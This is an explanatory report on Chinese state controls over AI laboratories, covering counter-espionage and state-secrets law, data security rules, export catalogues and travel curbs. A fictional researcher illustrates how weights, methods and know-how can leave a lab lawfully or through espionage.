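# China's state controls on AI researchers, data and laboratory information

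## What can leak from an AI laboratory, and who controls it in China

China's government limits what the country's artificial intelligence (AI) laboratories and their staff may disclose or transfer. Espionage and secrecy laws punish people who pass on protected information. Data law restricts which data may leave the country, and export rules ban some technology transfers abroad and require a licence for others. Officials also review foreign purchases of Chinese AI companies, and in 2026 they reportedly began requiring some researchers at private firms to ask permission before each trip abroad.

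It is not obvious whether these controls make Chinese work on frontier models (the most capable AI models in the world at a given time) harder to penetrate than the same work in the United States, partly because Chinese laboratories give away much of their work and partly because successful spying rarely becomes public anywhere. Penetration means obtaining a laboratory's non-public information without its consent, through a human source or by breaking into its computers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of AI risks, records no confirmed public theft of a model's weights as of December 2025. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts at least two frontier companies that have had research stolen and considers many more unreported cases likely, given how the companies guard their secrets and how hard it is to stop a skilled attacker. The lack of a known theft from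 a Chinese laboratory is therefore weak evidence that none has happened.

### What a laboratory holds

The most obvious thing to take from an AI laboratory is a trained model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who has them can run it. A laboratory also has training code, training data, unpublished methods, and plans, such as what the next model will be and how many chips it will need. Its staff also have tacit knowledge, which is know-how that papers and code do not fully record.

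Weights and methods pose different security problems. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study from the American research organisation RAND, point out that a company can keep weights on a few guarded servers, whereas methods spread more widely. A training recipe may exist as code on developers' machines, in an internal document and in its inventors' memories, so a thief can copy the code, steal the document or get an inventor to talk. Valuable methods can also be short. Experts whom the RAND team consulted said that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

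Stolen weights give the thief a working model at once, but only that model. A stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. The gain can be large. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. But some methods give an advantage for only weeks before others find them independently.

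A foreign government does not need to steal weights that a Chinese laboratory is about to publish. Unreleased models, training recipes and plans are probably still worth stealing. A government that wants to know how far a rival has come may care more about the plans than about any weights.

### How it gets out

Lin Yue is a fictional researcher who works on training methods at a private laboratory in Hangzhou, the eastern city where Alibaba and DeepSeek are based.

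Her team writes a paper, and the company makes an open-weight release, publishing the model's weights for anyone to download and run. Publication is the widest route by which information leaves the laboratory, and the laboratory chose it. The release may give away slightly more than the paper, because Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that access to weights can reveal some of the innovations that went into them.

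Lin then presents the paper at a conference in Singapore. Over dinner somebody asks why her team dropped a certain approach, and she explains. She hands over no document and may not notice that she has told her companion anything of value. The RAND study identifies 44 ways of obtaining a laboratory's methods, and its participating experts rated human sources and staff lapses as highly feasible routes for attackers at all five levels of capability it considers. Casual talk and conference presentations are among the major risks.

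An AI researcher who joins a foreign company without taking any files still knows which experiments failed, so her new employer need not repeat them. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) summarises earlier research on this "learning by hiring", in which firms acquire know-how by recruiting engineers from employers that have it. That research also found that limits on mobility materially affect how much outside knowledge firms can absorb. A government that wants to keep know-how at home therefore has a reason to control researchers' travel as well as laboratory data.

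Even if Lin stays in her job, the founders could sell the company to a foreign buyer, and the weights, code, data and most of the staff may then pass to new owners in one transaction. China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) treats such a change of ownership as a technology export when the technology is on its list. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), an announcement of 16 October, requires registration when a foreign party becomes the owner or actual controller of listed technology in China.

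The remaining routes involve somebody acting against the laboratory's wishes. A foreign intelligence service might pay or pressure Lin to copy internal documents, making her an insider, a person with authorised access who passes information out. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recounts a case in the opposite direction, in which a US court convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit, including designs for custom hardware. An intruder in another country might also enter the laboratory's network without help from any of its staff.

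### Lawful outflow and penetration

The paper, the open-weight release and a properly licensed sale are lawful outflow, because the laboratory consents and the state permits them. Copying by an insider and intrusion from abroad are penetration. The dinner in Singapore could be either. It is an ordinary professional conversation if Lin's companion is a curious scientist, but if the companion works for an intelligence service, Lin has become a human source without knowing it. Her new job abroad is also hard to classify, because her general skill is difficult to separate from her knowledge of her old employer's secrets.

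In China, a laboratory's consent may not be enough to transfer its technology abroad, because the state can also refuse. MOFCOM's test is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to somewhere outside, Xie and Huang (2026) report for the state news agency Xinhua in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*. Under the proposed rules, a foreigner who uses a Chinese model through a website or a programming interface receives no technology, but installing a restricted model on servers abroad counts as an export. Technology that a laboratory has already published falls outside the controls. The distinction affects open-weight companies. On 22 October, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global*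 (2026). Foreigners had been using DeepSeek's models long before that.

Each Chinese control needs to be assessed for whether it hinders spies or only willing sellers. A founder who sells restricted technology without permission breaks Chinese rules, even though nobody has penetrated the laboratory. For the comparison with the United States, it matters more that even strict export licensing does not stop intruders, because they do not apply for licences. Travel limits might hinder them, since they give a foreign intelligence service fewer chances to meet researchers outside China. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include restrictions on researchers' travel and communication among the measures for their two highest levels of protection, which are meant for the most capable attackers, and they expect that some measures at those levels may require government help.

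### Private firms under rules written for the state

Most employers of China's best AI researchers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, are private companies, but Beijing wrote its older rules on secrecy and travel with other people in mind. Firstpost's *Why China is asking school teachers to hand in their passports* traces the current travel restrictions to 2003 rules for key people, including middle- and high-level officials. According to South China Morning Post's *China’s expanding travel curbs are cutting off more state workers*, the restrictions are meant to stop corrupt officials from fleeing, prevent the theft of state secrets and keep foreign spies away. They have since spread widely, but mostly within the public sector. Deccan Herald's *China tightens leash on foreign travel for govt employees* reports that some kindergarten teachers, doctors and staff of state-owned enterprises have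 had to hand in their passports.

Secrecy law has a similar bias. The NPC Standing Committee's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) obliges every company and citizen to guard state secrets, but its day-to-day procedures apply to state bodies and organisations that handle such secrets. These organisations must vet the people they place in secret-related posts, and those people need approval to leave the country. NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets 2024 Revision Comparison Chart* (2024) gives the full set of duties in Chinese. The duties plainly cover a weapons designer, but they cover Lin Yue only if her work involves something that an authorised body has classified. Otherwise her methods are her employer's trade secrets, and the employer decides how much to spend on guarding them.

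This left a gap, which officials now seem to be closing person by person. Bloomberg reported in May 2026 that some founders, researchers and executives at private AI firms need approval before travelling abroad; ThePrint republished the story as *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026). Officials choose people for their importance to the country, not just their rank or employer. Some private-sector engineers previously had to report their travel plans but did not necessarily need approval. Nusca (2026), in *China restricts travel for top AI talent*, also calls the extension to private firms new, but is commenting on Bloomberg's story and adds no separate evidence. Ghosh (2026), in *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*, noted the same day that Reuters could not immediately verify the report.

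### The state bodies

Five bodies matter most to these controls. The Ministry of State Security (MSS) is China's main civilian intelligence and counter-espionage service. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates online services and cross-border data transfers, and has written most of the country's binding rules on AI. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) controls technology exports. The Ministry of Science and Technology issues the list of controlled technologies jointly with MOFCOM and advises the leadership on where science is heading. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's economic planner, writes detailed rules on Chinese investment abroad and coordinates AI policy among the ministries.

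Much of this system is not public, including that last role. According to Sheehan's guide to the Chinese AI bureaucracy, *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, the leadership gave the role to the NDRC after the release of ChatGPT but never announced it, and outsiders do not know how the coordination works or how well. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* names several other bodies involved in AI, including the police ministry and the armed forces.

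No single office therefore decides what may leave Lin's laboratory. The CAC handles a dataset bound for a foreign partner, MOFCOM handles a licence for her model, and the MSS handles a suspicion that she is working for a foreign service. It is less clear who approves her holiday, since Bloomberg's sources mention only "relevant authorities".

### The ranks of Chinese rules

Laws rank highest among Chinese rules. The National People's Congress (the legislature) or its Standing Committee passes them, usually in broad terms. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues regulations that make the laws more specific, and ministries then write measures and catalogues with the working detail. Officials also give unpublished instructions, which rank below all of these.

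Export control shows how the published ranks fit together. Article 20 of the Foreign Trade Law empowers the trade ministry (MOFCOM), with other departments, to list technologies whose export is forbidden or restricted, as a ministry spokesperson explained in CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). A State Council regulation governs the import and export of technology. The list is the export catalogue, which MOFCOM and the science ministry revise. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) notes that the catalogue does not describe how officials review an application. Those steps are in other laws and regulations.

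The rules on state secrets and outbound investment follow the same pattern. The legislature revised the State Secrets Law in February 2024, and the State Council then added 74 articles of implementing rules, which took effect on 1 September (Xinhua, *China unveils rules for implementing Law on Guarding State Secrets*, 2024). A State Council regulation on outbound investment took effect on 1 July 2026. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade academy, stresses that a regulation of this rank binds all the competent authorities (Ma, *China’s new regulation on outbound investment takes effect*, 2026). Ma's article, in the state-run *Global Times*, presents the regulation as a step in opening up, while Jennings (2026), in *Beijing asserts control over China’s offshore tech transfers with landmark law*, emphasizes control. The NDRC's more detailed measures replaced its 2017 rules (Xinhua, *China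 issues revised administrative measures for outbound investment*, 2026) and came into force on 1 December (Global Times, *China’s revised administrative measures for outbound investment take effect*, 2026).

Lower-ranking rules can change quickly. On 16 October 2026, MOFCOM proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the catalogue and invited comments until 15 November. The announcement also imposed an interim duty, effective immediately, to register exports of those technologies, including exports already under way.

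An unpublished instruction is quicker still, but far harder to study because outsiders have no text to check. They learn of it when somebody talks to a journalist, and they cannot tell how many people it applies to or whether officials have since changed it. The reported travel approvals are of this kind, as is their extension to some spouses and children, which Bloomberg reported in September and InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) repeats.

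Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* dates the turn in Chinese lawmaking towards national security to 2014. Baker McKenzie's *China further enhances state secrets protection* (2024) treats the 2023 revision of the espionage law and the 2024 revision of the secrecy law as parts of one body of security law.

| Date | Step | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Counter-Espionage Law | Law |
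| 2021 | Data Security Law | Law |
| 2023 | Revised Counter-Espionage Law | Law |
| May 2024 | Revised State Secrets Law takes effect | Law |
| September 2024 | Implementing rules for the State Secrets Law take effect | State Council regulation |
| March 2025 | Press report that officials advised leading AI staff against visiting the US | Unpublished instruction |
| July 2025 | Update of the export catalogue | Ministry catalogue |
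| April 2026 | Order to the US company Meta to undo its purchase of the AI firm Manus | Decision in a single case |
| May 2026 | Press report of travel approval for some private-sector AI staff | Unpublished instruction |
| July 2026 | Outbound investment regulation takes effect | State Council regulation |
| September 2026 | Press report that travel approval now covers some families | Unpublished instruction |
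| October 2026 | Draft AI entries for the export catalogue; interim registration begins | Ministry announcement |
| December 2026 | NDRC measures on outbound investment take effect | Ministry measures |

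## The Counter-Espionage Law and the protection of state secrets

If Lin Yue tells the wrong person about an unpublished training method, several laws could apply. The Counter-Espionage Law defines espionage and sets out how the MSS and its local branches may investigate it. The State Secrets Law defines what counts as a state secret and who may classify it. Neither law has a provision on AI. The Criminal Law provides for long prison terms, and courts were already applying its article on passing secrets to foreigners more than two decades ago.

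### The 2014 and 2023 definitions of espionage

The legislature passed the Counter-Espionage Law in November 2014 and revised it on 26 April 2023. The revision took effect on 1 July. The table compares the definition of espionage in Article 4 of the revised law with the earlier definition. The revised definition comes from the official English translation, the National People's Congress' *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), and the earlier one from *China amends the Anti-Espionage Law* (2023), a briefing by the law firm Hogan Lovells.

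| Element | 2014 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | A foreign organisation or individual, anyone it directs or funds, or anyone in China who colludes with it | Unchanged |
| For whom | A spy organisation, or any other foreign organisation or individual | Unchanged |
| What they obtain or hand over | State secrets or intelligence | Also "any other document, data, material or article related to national security or interests" |
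| Dealings with a spy organisation | Joining it or accepting a task from it | Also surrendering to it |
| Turning officials | Instigating, luring or bribing them | Also coercing them |
| Attacks on computer networks | Not listed | Attacks by or for a spy organisation on state bodies, organisations that handle secrets, or key information infrastructure |
| Country spied on | China | Also a third country, if the spying uses Chinese territory, people or organisations and endangers China's security |

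Both versions of the law cover foreign parties that have no connection with a spy agency, including companies, universities and individual professors. In such cases, a Chinese researcher commits espionage only if she acts at the foreign party's instigation, with its money or in collusion with it, but the law does not define collusion.

The law does not define the phrase about documents and data either. Hogan Lovells thought a broad reading could cover "important data", a protected grade in China's data laws, as well as documents from ordinary operations in telecommunications, energy, transport or finance. An AI laboratory's training data or chip plans might qualify by the same reasoning, but the text leaves this unclear.

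The older word "intelligence" was already broad. For criminal trials, the Supreme People's Court's *Interpretations of Certain Issues Regarding the Specific Laws to be Used* (2000) defined it as matters that concern the nation's security and interests and either are not public or should not become public under the relevant rules. The phrase added in 2023 does not require the material to be non-public, so its wording could cover published papers that someone in China collects and sorts for a foreign client.

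The new item on network attacks covers only attacks on state bodies, organisations that handle secrets, and key infrastructure. It would not cover an attack on a private laboratory that handles no secrets unless the authorities counted the laboratory's servers as key infrastructure. A foreign intelligence service that broke into such a laboratory would probably still commit espionage under the first item of Article 4, which covers anything a spy organisation does that endangers China's national security.

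### What investigators may do

Suppose the state security bureau in Hangzhou hears that somebody at Lin's laboratory is sending documents abroad. After showing their credentials, its officers may check identity papers and question staff under Article 24. With approval from the head of a state security organ at city level or above, they may inspect electronic equipment and software under Article 25. If they find a danger to national security, they order the laboratory to remove it, and they may seal or seize the equipment if the laboratory refuses or the danger remains. They need the same level of approval to read and take documents and data under Article 26. They may not go beyond what the assignment requires, but the laboratory has to cooperate. Both approvals come from within the state security service, not from a court.

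Under Article 27 of the Counter-Espionage Law, the head of the department handling a case must approve a summons for questioning. Officers may then question the person for up to eight hours, or 24 if the case is complex and could lead to detention or a criminal charge. They may not issue one summons straight after another. They must tell the family why they have summoned the person, unless that is impossible or might hinder the investigation. Articles 28 to 30 allow officers to search people and premises, ask about a suspect's property, and freeze or seize property they suspect has been used for espionage. At least two officers must carry out these measures, and they must record important searches and seizures on video. A suspect's colleagues may not refuse to give evidence. Under Article 60, a person who knows of espionage crimes and withholds evidence risks up to ten days' detention and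 a fine of up to 30,000 yuan, even if the refusal is not itself a crime.

Article 33 contains two grounds for an exit ban. A provincial state security organ can have the immigration authorities stop anyone it suspects of espionage from leaving the country. The MSS can also bar a Chinese citizen who is not a suspect if it thinks the person may harm national security or cause significant losses to national interests once abroad. This second ground could apply to a researcher only because of what she knows. The ban lasts for a set period, and the state security organ must lift it when the reason for it no longer applies.

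Hogan Lovells lists the summons, searches, property inquiries and exit restrictions as additions made by the revision, but notes that other Chinese legislation already contained most of them. For example, the 2017 *Implementing Rules of the Anti-Espionage Law of the People's Republic of China* allowed state security organs to stop espionage suspects from leaving the country.

A person who objects to an administrative penalty or compulsory measure has 60 days to ask for an official review, and 15 days after the review to sue. If the officers suspect a crime, they open a criminal case and the Criminal Procedure Law applies. *The New Amendments to the PRC's Counter-Espionage Law*, a commentary on the draft, says investigators can then hold a suspect incommunicado for six months before ordinary criminal procedure begins. For somebody in Lin's position, such detention is more serious than any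 of the time limits in Article 27.

### What employers must do

Chinese companies have had a general duty to prevent espionage since the National People's Congress' *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2014). Article 12 of the revised law specifically requires every enterprise to take precautions, teach its staff about national security and organise them to guard against spies. A private laboratory has these duties even if it never handles a state secret.

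The sanctions for employers that neglect their duty to guard against espionage are mild. Under Article 56, in the National People's Congress translation, the state security organ can order an employer to improve and summon its managers for a talk. If harm follows, it can issue a warning or a notice of criticism, and in serious cases other departments discipline the people responsible. The article provides for no fine, whereas a company that itself commits espionage faces a fine of up to 500,000 yuan, or up to five times its illegal gains if those are larger, and may lose its licence.

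Stricter duties apply to organisations that the authorities have designated as vulnerable to espionage. The MSS set out most of these duties in rules of 26 April 2021 (translated in Northwestern Polytechnical University's *Ministry of State Security Announces Order No. 1 of 2021*, 2021), two years before the revision added the designation system to the law. State security organs draw up the list with other departments. They consider an organisation's industry, the secrecy of its work, its foreign connections and any past security incidents, and notify each organisation in writing. According to Hogan Lovells, the list is confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether DeepSeek or Alibaba is on it.

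Article 9 of the 2021 rules requires a designated organisation to:

- vet people before they take up posts that involve secrets, and have them sign a security undertaking;
- have staff who handle secrets or deal with foreigners report matters that bear on national security;
- brief staff before they travel abroad, supervise them while they are away and interview them when they return;
- install technical protection that meets counter-espionage standards, and inspect its own security regularly.

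Article 15 extends the briefings and interviews to researchers who go abroad for study or exchange, and makes state security and science officials responsible for guiding research institutions in carrying them out. The rules do not specify whether a private company's laboratory counts as a research institution.

If Lin's employer is on the list, it should brief her before the Singapore conference and ask her afterwards whom she met. Neither step prevents the dinner, but the briefing might make her wary of a stranger's technical questions, and the interview might help her employer notice that the same stranger has approached two of her colleagues. These rules directly address the staff lapses that the RAND study warned about.

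The MSS can also inspect an organisation's precautions after a tip-off, after discovering a risk, at the organisation's own request or for other counter-espionage needs. Its officers can enter the premises, test equipment and networks, and test systems remotely after giving notice. They can order the organisation to isolate or stop using a system. An inspection could give a private laboratory expert help against intruders, but it also gives the state a close look at the laboratory's systems.

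### What counts as a state secret

Article 2 of the State Secrets Law defines a state secret as a matter that concerns national security and interests, has been designated through the legal procedure, and may be known only to a limited group for a limited time. Article 13 includes science and technology among the fields from which secrets may come. The law classifies secrets by the harm a leak would do, and the NPC Standing Committee translation calls the three levels top secret, secret and confidential. Under the Chinese text published by NPC Observer, secrecy normally lasts at most 30 years for top secret matters, 20 for secret and ten for confidential.

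Under Article 17, central and provincial bodies, and organisations that they authorise, may classify at all three levels. City-level bodies may use only the lower two. The 2024 revision added that, in special circumstances, the national or a provincial secrecy department may grant classification powers to an organisation that could not otherwise receive them. The new implementing regulation requires bodies with these powers to keep an up-to-date list of their secret matters, according to China Justice Observer's *China Updates Regulation for State Secrets Law* (2024). The official rules on what falls within each level circulate only "within a relevant range", so a researcher outside the system cannot check whether they cover her subject.

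A private laboratory's training method can therefore become a state secret, but commercial or strategic value alone does not make it one. This is most likely to happen through government work. If a laboratory adapts a model for the armed forces and uses classified material, Article 18 requires any classification of the resulting work to follow the level of the original. Article 41 also requires companies that do weapons research to pass a review and hold a secrecy qualification. A method that Lin develops for a public chatbot has no such connection to government work.

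Article 7 of the revised State Secrets Law limits the duty to appoint somebody to protect state secrets to state organs and organisations that deal with such secrets. Morrison Foerster's *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect* reads the changes similarly, but WilmerHale's *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024) argues that Article 8 imposes this duty on every organisation, including private and foreign ones.

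China Daily's *State secrets law revised to handle online leaks* (2024) reports that the secrecy administration, when explaining the revision, named AI among the fast-moving technologies that made it necessary to encourage research on ways of guarding secrets. This statement is about tools for protecting secrets and does not imply that AI methods are secret.

### Work secrets

Article 64 of the revised law adds a weaker category called work secrets. These are matters that state organs and organisations handling state secrets produce or obtain in their work, and that are not state secrets but would have "certain adverse effects" if leaked. The October 2023 draft specified the harm as hindering the body's work or damaging national security or the public interest. The final version dropped that wording and left the details to separate rules.

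WilmerHale warns that officials could interpret the term broadly enough to cover what a consultant learns through ordinary research. According to NBC Chicago, Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School, founder of the translation site China Law Translate, called the article "the most problematic" in the revision because individual departments might label too much information. Geopolitechs considers the worry exaggerated because the term was already in the 2005 Civil Servant Law and the new article is about government staff. Geopolitechs compares the category to the "controlled unclassified information" that US agencies protect.

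For an AI laboratory, the text supports Geopolitechs, because a private company's method is not something a government body has produced. A problem is more likely if Lin's employer describes the method to a ministry, for instance in a licence application. The ministry would then have obtained the information in the course of its work and could treat its own file as a work secret. That would bind the officials who read the file, but it would not obviously stop Lin from talking about her own research.

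### A conversation with a foreign colleague

Lin emails a description of an unpublished method to a co-author at a European university. The file has no secrecy marking, she receives no money, and neither has any connection to an intelligence service.

Under Article 110 of the *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China*, a charge of joining a spy organisation or accepting its mission would fail because no such organisation is involved. Article 111 is more dangerous for her because it punishes anyone who steals, spies out, buys or illegally provides state secrets or intelligence for a foreign organisation or individual. The co-author is a foreign individual, and the Supreme People's Court has confirmed that sending material over the internet counts as providing it.

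The prosecutor would then have to show that the method was a state secret or intelligence. This would be simple if an authorised body had classified it. Otherwise, the prosecutor could argue that it was intelligence under the court's broad definition. The national secrecy department or a provincial one decides after the event whether an item is a state secret and at what level. Since 2023, Article 38 of the Counter-Espionage Law has also provided for these departments to decide whether an item is intelligence and to assess the harm. Lin could answer that the method was already public, or that it was only a way to train a commercial product more cheaply.

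Under Article 5 of the court's interpretation, a researcher who passes on an unmarked item is guilty of passing on a state secret if she knew, or should have known, that it related to the nation's security and interests. It is easy to prove that she should have known if her employer has given security briefings or told her not to discuss the method. MOFCOM's draft AI entries for the export catalogue might also help a prosecutor, because a public list makes it harder for her to claim ignorance.

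The prosecutor would also have to show that she provided the method illegally. If her manager had approved the collaboration and no authority had classified or restricted the method, it is hard to see what would make the email illegal. If she had ignored a company ban, the prosecutor would have a stronger case, although breaking an employer's rule does not in itself endanger the state.

Lin's prison sentence depends on what she passed on. Under the court's interpretation, passing on one confidential item or intelligence carries up to five years in minor cases. One item classified as secret, three classified as confidential, or serious damage carries five to ten years. A single top secret item carries at least ten years and possibly life, and the court allowed for the death penalty in the gravest cases. Lin's email would probably fall in the lowest band, unless officials concluded that it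 had done serious damage.

The authorities also have options short of an Article 111 case. The state security organ could treat the email as non-criminal espionage, using the broader phrase about documents and data. It would have to show that she colluded with the co-author, or that he instigated or paid for her act. Article 54 of the Counter-Espionage Law allows a warning, or up to 15 days' detention with a fine of up to 50,000 yuan. The fine can be higher if she gained more than that. Her employer could instead complain that she had disclosed a trade secret. China Services Info's *SPC and SPP issue judicial interpretation clarifying criminal threshold* (2025) reports that, under a 2025 interpretation, such an infringement is serious enough for criminal liability if losses or illegal gains exceed 300,000 yuan (about $41,000). A trade secret charge looks more natural for an ordinary commercial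 method because it does not require a link to national security.

### Enforcement

The best-known actions against foreign businesses in 2023 came before the revised law took effect. Authorities in Beijing detained five Chinese employees of Mintz Group, an American corporate investigations firm, and closed its office there. In April, officers questioned staff at the Shanghai office of the consultancy Bain and took away computers and phones but detained nobody. The China Project's *Should you be frightened by China's revision to the anti-espionage law?* (2023) describes both raids and the March arrest of a Japanese executive of the drugmaker Astellas on espionage charges. These cases show that officials already had enough power to raid a company and hold its staff, but they cannot show what the revision changed.

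An earlier case is closer to Lin's dinner in Singapore. In February 2022 officers in Beijing detained Dong Yuyu, a senior editor at a Communist Party newspaper, while he was at lunch with a Japanese diplomat. He had met foreign diplomats and journalists for decades, which his family called a normal part of his work. According to The China Project, investigators later examined those meetings as evidence that he was a foreign agent. Obtaining technical material had also led to prison, even four years before the Counter-Espionage Law existed. Dui Hua, a human rights organisation, records that in July 2010 a court sentenced Xue Feng, an American citizen, to eight years, partly for obtaining 15 geological reports that the authorities classed as intelligence.

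On the revised law's first anniversary, the state-run *Global Times* reported that the security agencies had foiled a number of foreign operations, and highlighted a case involving Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6 (Liu, 2024, *Numerous espionage activities thwarted since Counter-Espionage Law revision*). The Chinese state has an interest in making this claim.

None of these cases concerns an AI laboratory, though investigators may still have investigated such laboratories, since the authorities handle national security cases more secretively than others, as Daum told The China Project. There is no known judgment in which a Chinese court treated a model-training method as intelligence or a state secret, so the analysis of Lin's email rests on the legal texts and on cases from other fields.

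### How much the revision changed

In June 2023, shortly before the revision took effect, the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center warned companies about it in *Safeguarding Our Future* (2023). The centre, which coordinates American counter-intelligence, argued that because the law leaves its terms undefined, any document or item could count as relevant to China's national security. It warned of legal risks for foreign companies, journalists, academics and researchers. Zhang (2023), of the University of Technology Sydney, pointed out that the law now covered more than leaks of state secrets and intelligence and added new surveillance powers.

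Daum thinks the change was smaller than this suggests. He told The China Project that the court's definition of intelligence was already so wide that state security had "an enormous amount of discretion" before 2023, and that the legislature "doubled down" on the problem when it could have fixed it. According to Allen & Overy's *The revised PRC Counter-Espionage law* (2023), the revision brought together scattered rules that officials had issued since 2014, which supports part of his argument. The 2017 implementing rules were also broad. They connected espionage with acts such as spreading distorted information that endangers state security, according to the Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*.

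*Navigating China's National Security Compliance*, by the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, takes the opposite view, describing the 2014 law as hasty, with a narrow definition of espionage and inadequate arrangements for prevention. This is fair if the 2014 law is read by itself, since its definition was shorter and left much of the detail to other rules, but it is less convincing when the law is read together with the court's interpretation and the 2017 rules.

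Daum's argument is more convincing on prison sentences, because Article 111 still refers only to state secrets and intelligence, and the court had defined intelligence broadly more than 20 years before the revision. The American warning is stronger on lesser penalties, since the new phrase gives officers a basis for fines and short detention when they cannot prove that something was intelligence. Allen & Overy also lists the express penalties for companies, including the loss of a business licence, among the significant changes.

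The revision may also make researchers more cautious. On the day it took effect, Daum expected a "chilling effect" on Chinese citizens who have contact with foreigners, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *China's sweeping new anti-espionage law comes into effect* (2023). Lin cannot find out beforehand how a secrecy department would judge her method, so her safest course is to say little to foreign colleagues about unpublished work. If many researchers do the same, foreign intelligence officers and the foreign scientists Chinese laboratories want to work with will both learn less from casual conversation.

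## The Data Security Law and what it covers in an AI laboratory

Under the Data Security Law, in force since 1 September 2021, officials grade data by the harm a leak would do. The grade determines how a company must guard the data and whether it needs permission to send them abroad. This differs from the test for espionage, which in Lin Yue's case depended partly on who received the email. Almost every file in an AI laboratory falls under the Data Security Law, but probably few have a grade that brings strict duties.

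### Core, important and ordinary data

Article 3 defines data as any record of information in electronic or other form, according to *Translation* (2021), an English version by DigiChina, a Stanford University project. Article 21 sorts data into grades. The highest grade, core data, covers data that bear on the country's security, the sectors its economy depends on, essential parts of people's daily lives or major interests of the public. Next come important data, which the law does not define, and all remaining data are ordinary.

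A national coordination body oversees the grading, and each region and government department draws up a catalogue of important data for its own area or industry. Xinhua's *China issues regulations on network data security management* (2024) announced the State Council's Regulation on Network Data Security Management, which took effect on 1 January 2025 and keeps this arrangement. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing’s Latest Data Security Regulations Create Framework* explains that the regulation also makes companies responsible for classifying their own data and reporting any important data. Under Shanghai's trial rules on data exports, *数据出境负面清单管理办法（试行）*, city regulators organise companies to grade their data, compile a catalogue and file it with the national body. Officials therefore make the final decision on how a company's data is classified.

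The car industry provides an example of a catalogue. Beijing Municipal Government's *中国（北京）自由贸易试验区数据出境管理清单（负面清单）（2024版）* (2024) classes data on the movement of people and vehicles around military zones, defence companies and government offices as important. The next edition, Beijing Municipal Government's *中国（北京）自由贸易试验区、国家服务业扩大开放综合示范区数据出境管理清单（负面清单）（2025 版）* (2025), adds data that could reveal such information when combined and analysed. If regulators applied the same reasoning to AI companies, this addition could matter to them, because a training set combines a very large number of individually harmless records.

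A laboratory without a catalogue to consult is fairly safe from punishment for failing to identify important data. The legal publisher Conventus Law reports that the CAC does not consider this failure a violation if the company's sector has no standards or filing rules and no authority has notified the company. Lin has no similar assurance about what counts as "intelligence" under espionage law.

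### Duties and fines

Every company that handles data must have a security management system, train its staff and take technical precautions. It must watch for risks, act on leaks at once, and tell users and regulators about security incidents. A company with important data must also name the people and the management body responsible for security, and send regulators periodic risk assessments. The law calls for a stricter system for core data but leaves the details to other rules.

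The 2025 regulation added duties that concern insiders more directly. According to the consultancy Asia Growth Partners, companies with important data must run security background checks on key personnel and assess the risks before sharing such data. Article 28 extends these obligations to any company that processes the personal information of at least 10 million people. A popular chatbot would easily reach that number, so its developer may have to vet key staff even if the company holds no important data. According to AppInChina's translation of the *Regulation on Network Data Security Management*, a company that finds signs of a crime while handling a security incident, such as an intrusion at a laboratory, must report them to the police or state security and help the investigation.

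Since 20 August 2026, companies with important data have had to assess their data security risks every year. Allen & Gledhill's *China introduces new requirements for network data security risk assessments* describes the new measures as the first joint ministerial rules devoted to such assessments. A company may do the assessment itself or hire an assessor, and must file its report within 20 working days, according to Geopolitechs' *China's Final Data Security Risk Assessment Rules*. The CAC's draft had allowed ten. Companies with only ordinary data are encouraged, but not required, to do an assessment every three years. The risks to examine include memorisation, in which a model reproduces pieces of its training data or somebody's personal information.

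Articles 45 to 48 of the Data Security Law set these fines, in yuan:

| Breach | Company | Responsible individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Neglecting protection, monitoring or risk assessment | 50,000 to 500,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| The same, with a refusal to correct it or serious consequences such as a large leak | 500,000 to 2 million | 50,000 to 200,000 |
| Breaking the rules on core data and endangering national sovereignty, security or development interests | 2 million to 10 million | None specified |
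| Illegally sending important data abroad | 100,000 to 1 million; up to 10 million in serious cases | Up to 1 million |
| Refusing data to Chinese police or state security | 50,000 to 500,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| Giving data to foreign courts or police without approval | 100,000 to 1 million; up to 5 million in serious cases | 10,000 to 100,000; up to 500,000 in serious cases |

The Chinese text of Article 46 sets a higher band of fines for serious cases of illegal data export, which DigiChina's translation omits. These fines are small for a company like Alibaba. In the more serious cases, the authorities can also suspend a company's business or revoke its licences, which would do far more harm.

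Article 36's ban on giving data to foreign courts and police without Chinese approval applies to every grade of data. Suppose an American publisher sues Lin's employer in California for training a model on its books, and the judge orders the company to hand over the training set. If the servers are in Hangzhou, the company needs a Chinese authority's approval before it can comply. Without approval, it could face a penalty in California for refusing or a fine in China for obeying. Article 36 does not cover giving data to a foreign company. Article 35 requires companies to cooperate when Chinese police or state security obtain data for an investigation or to safeguard national security.

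### Sending data abroad

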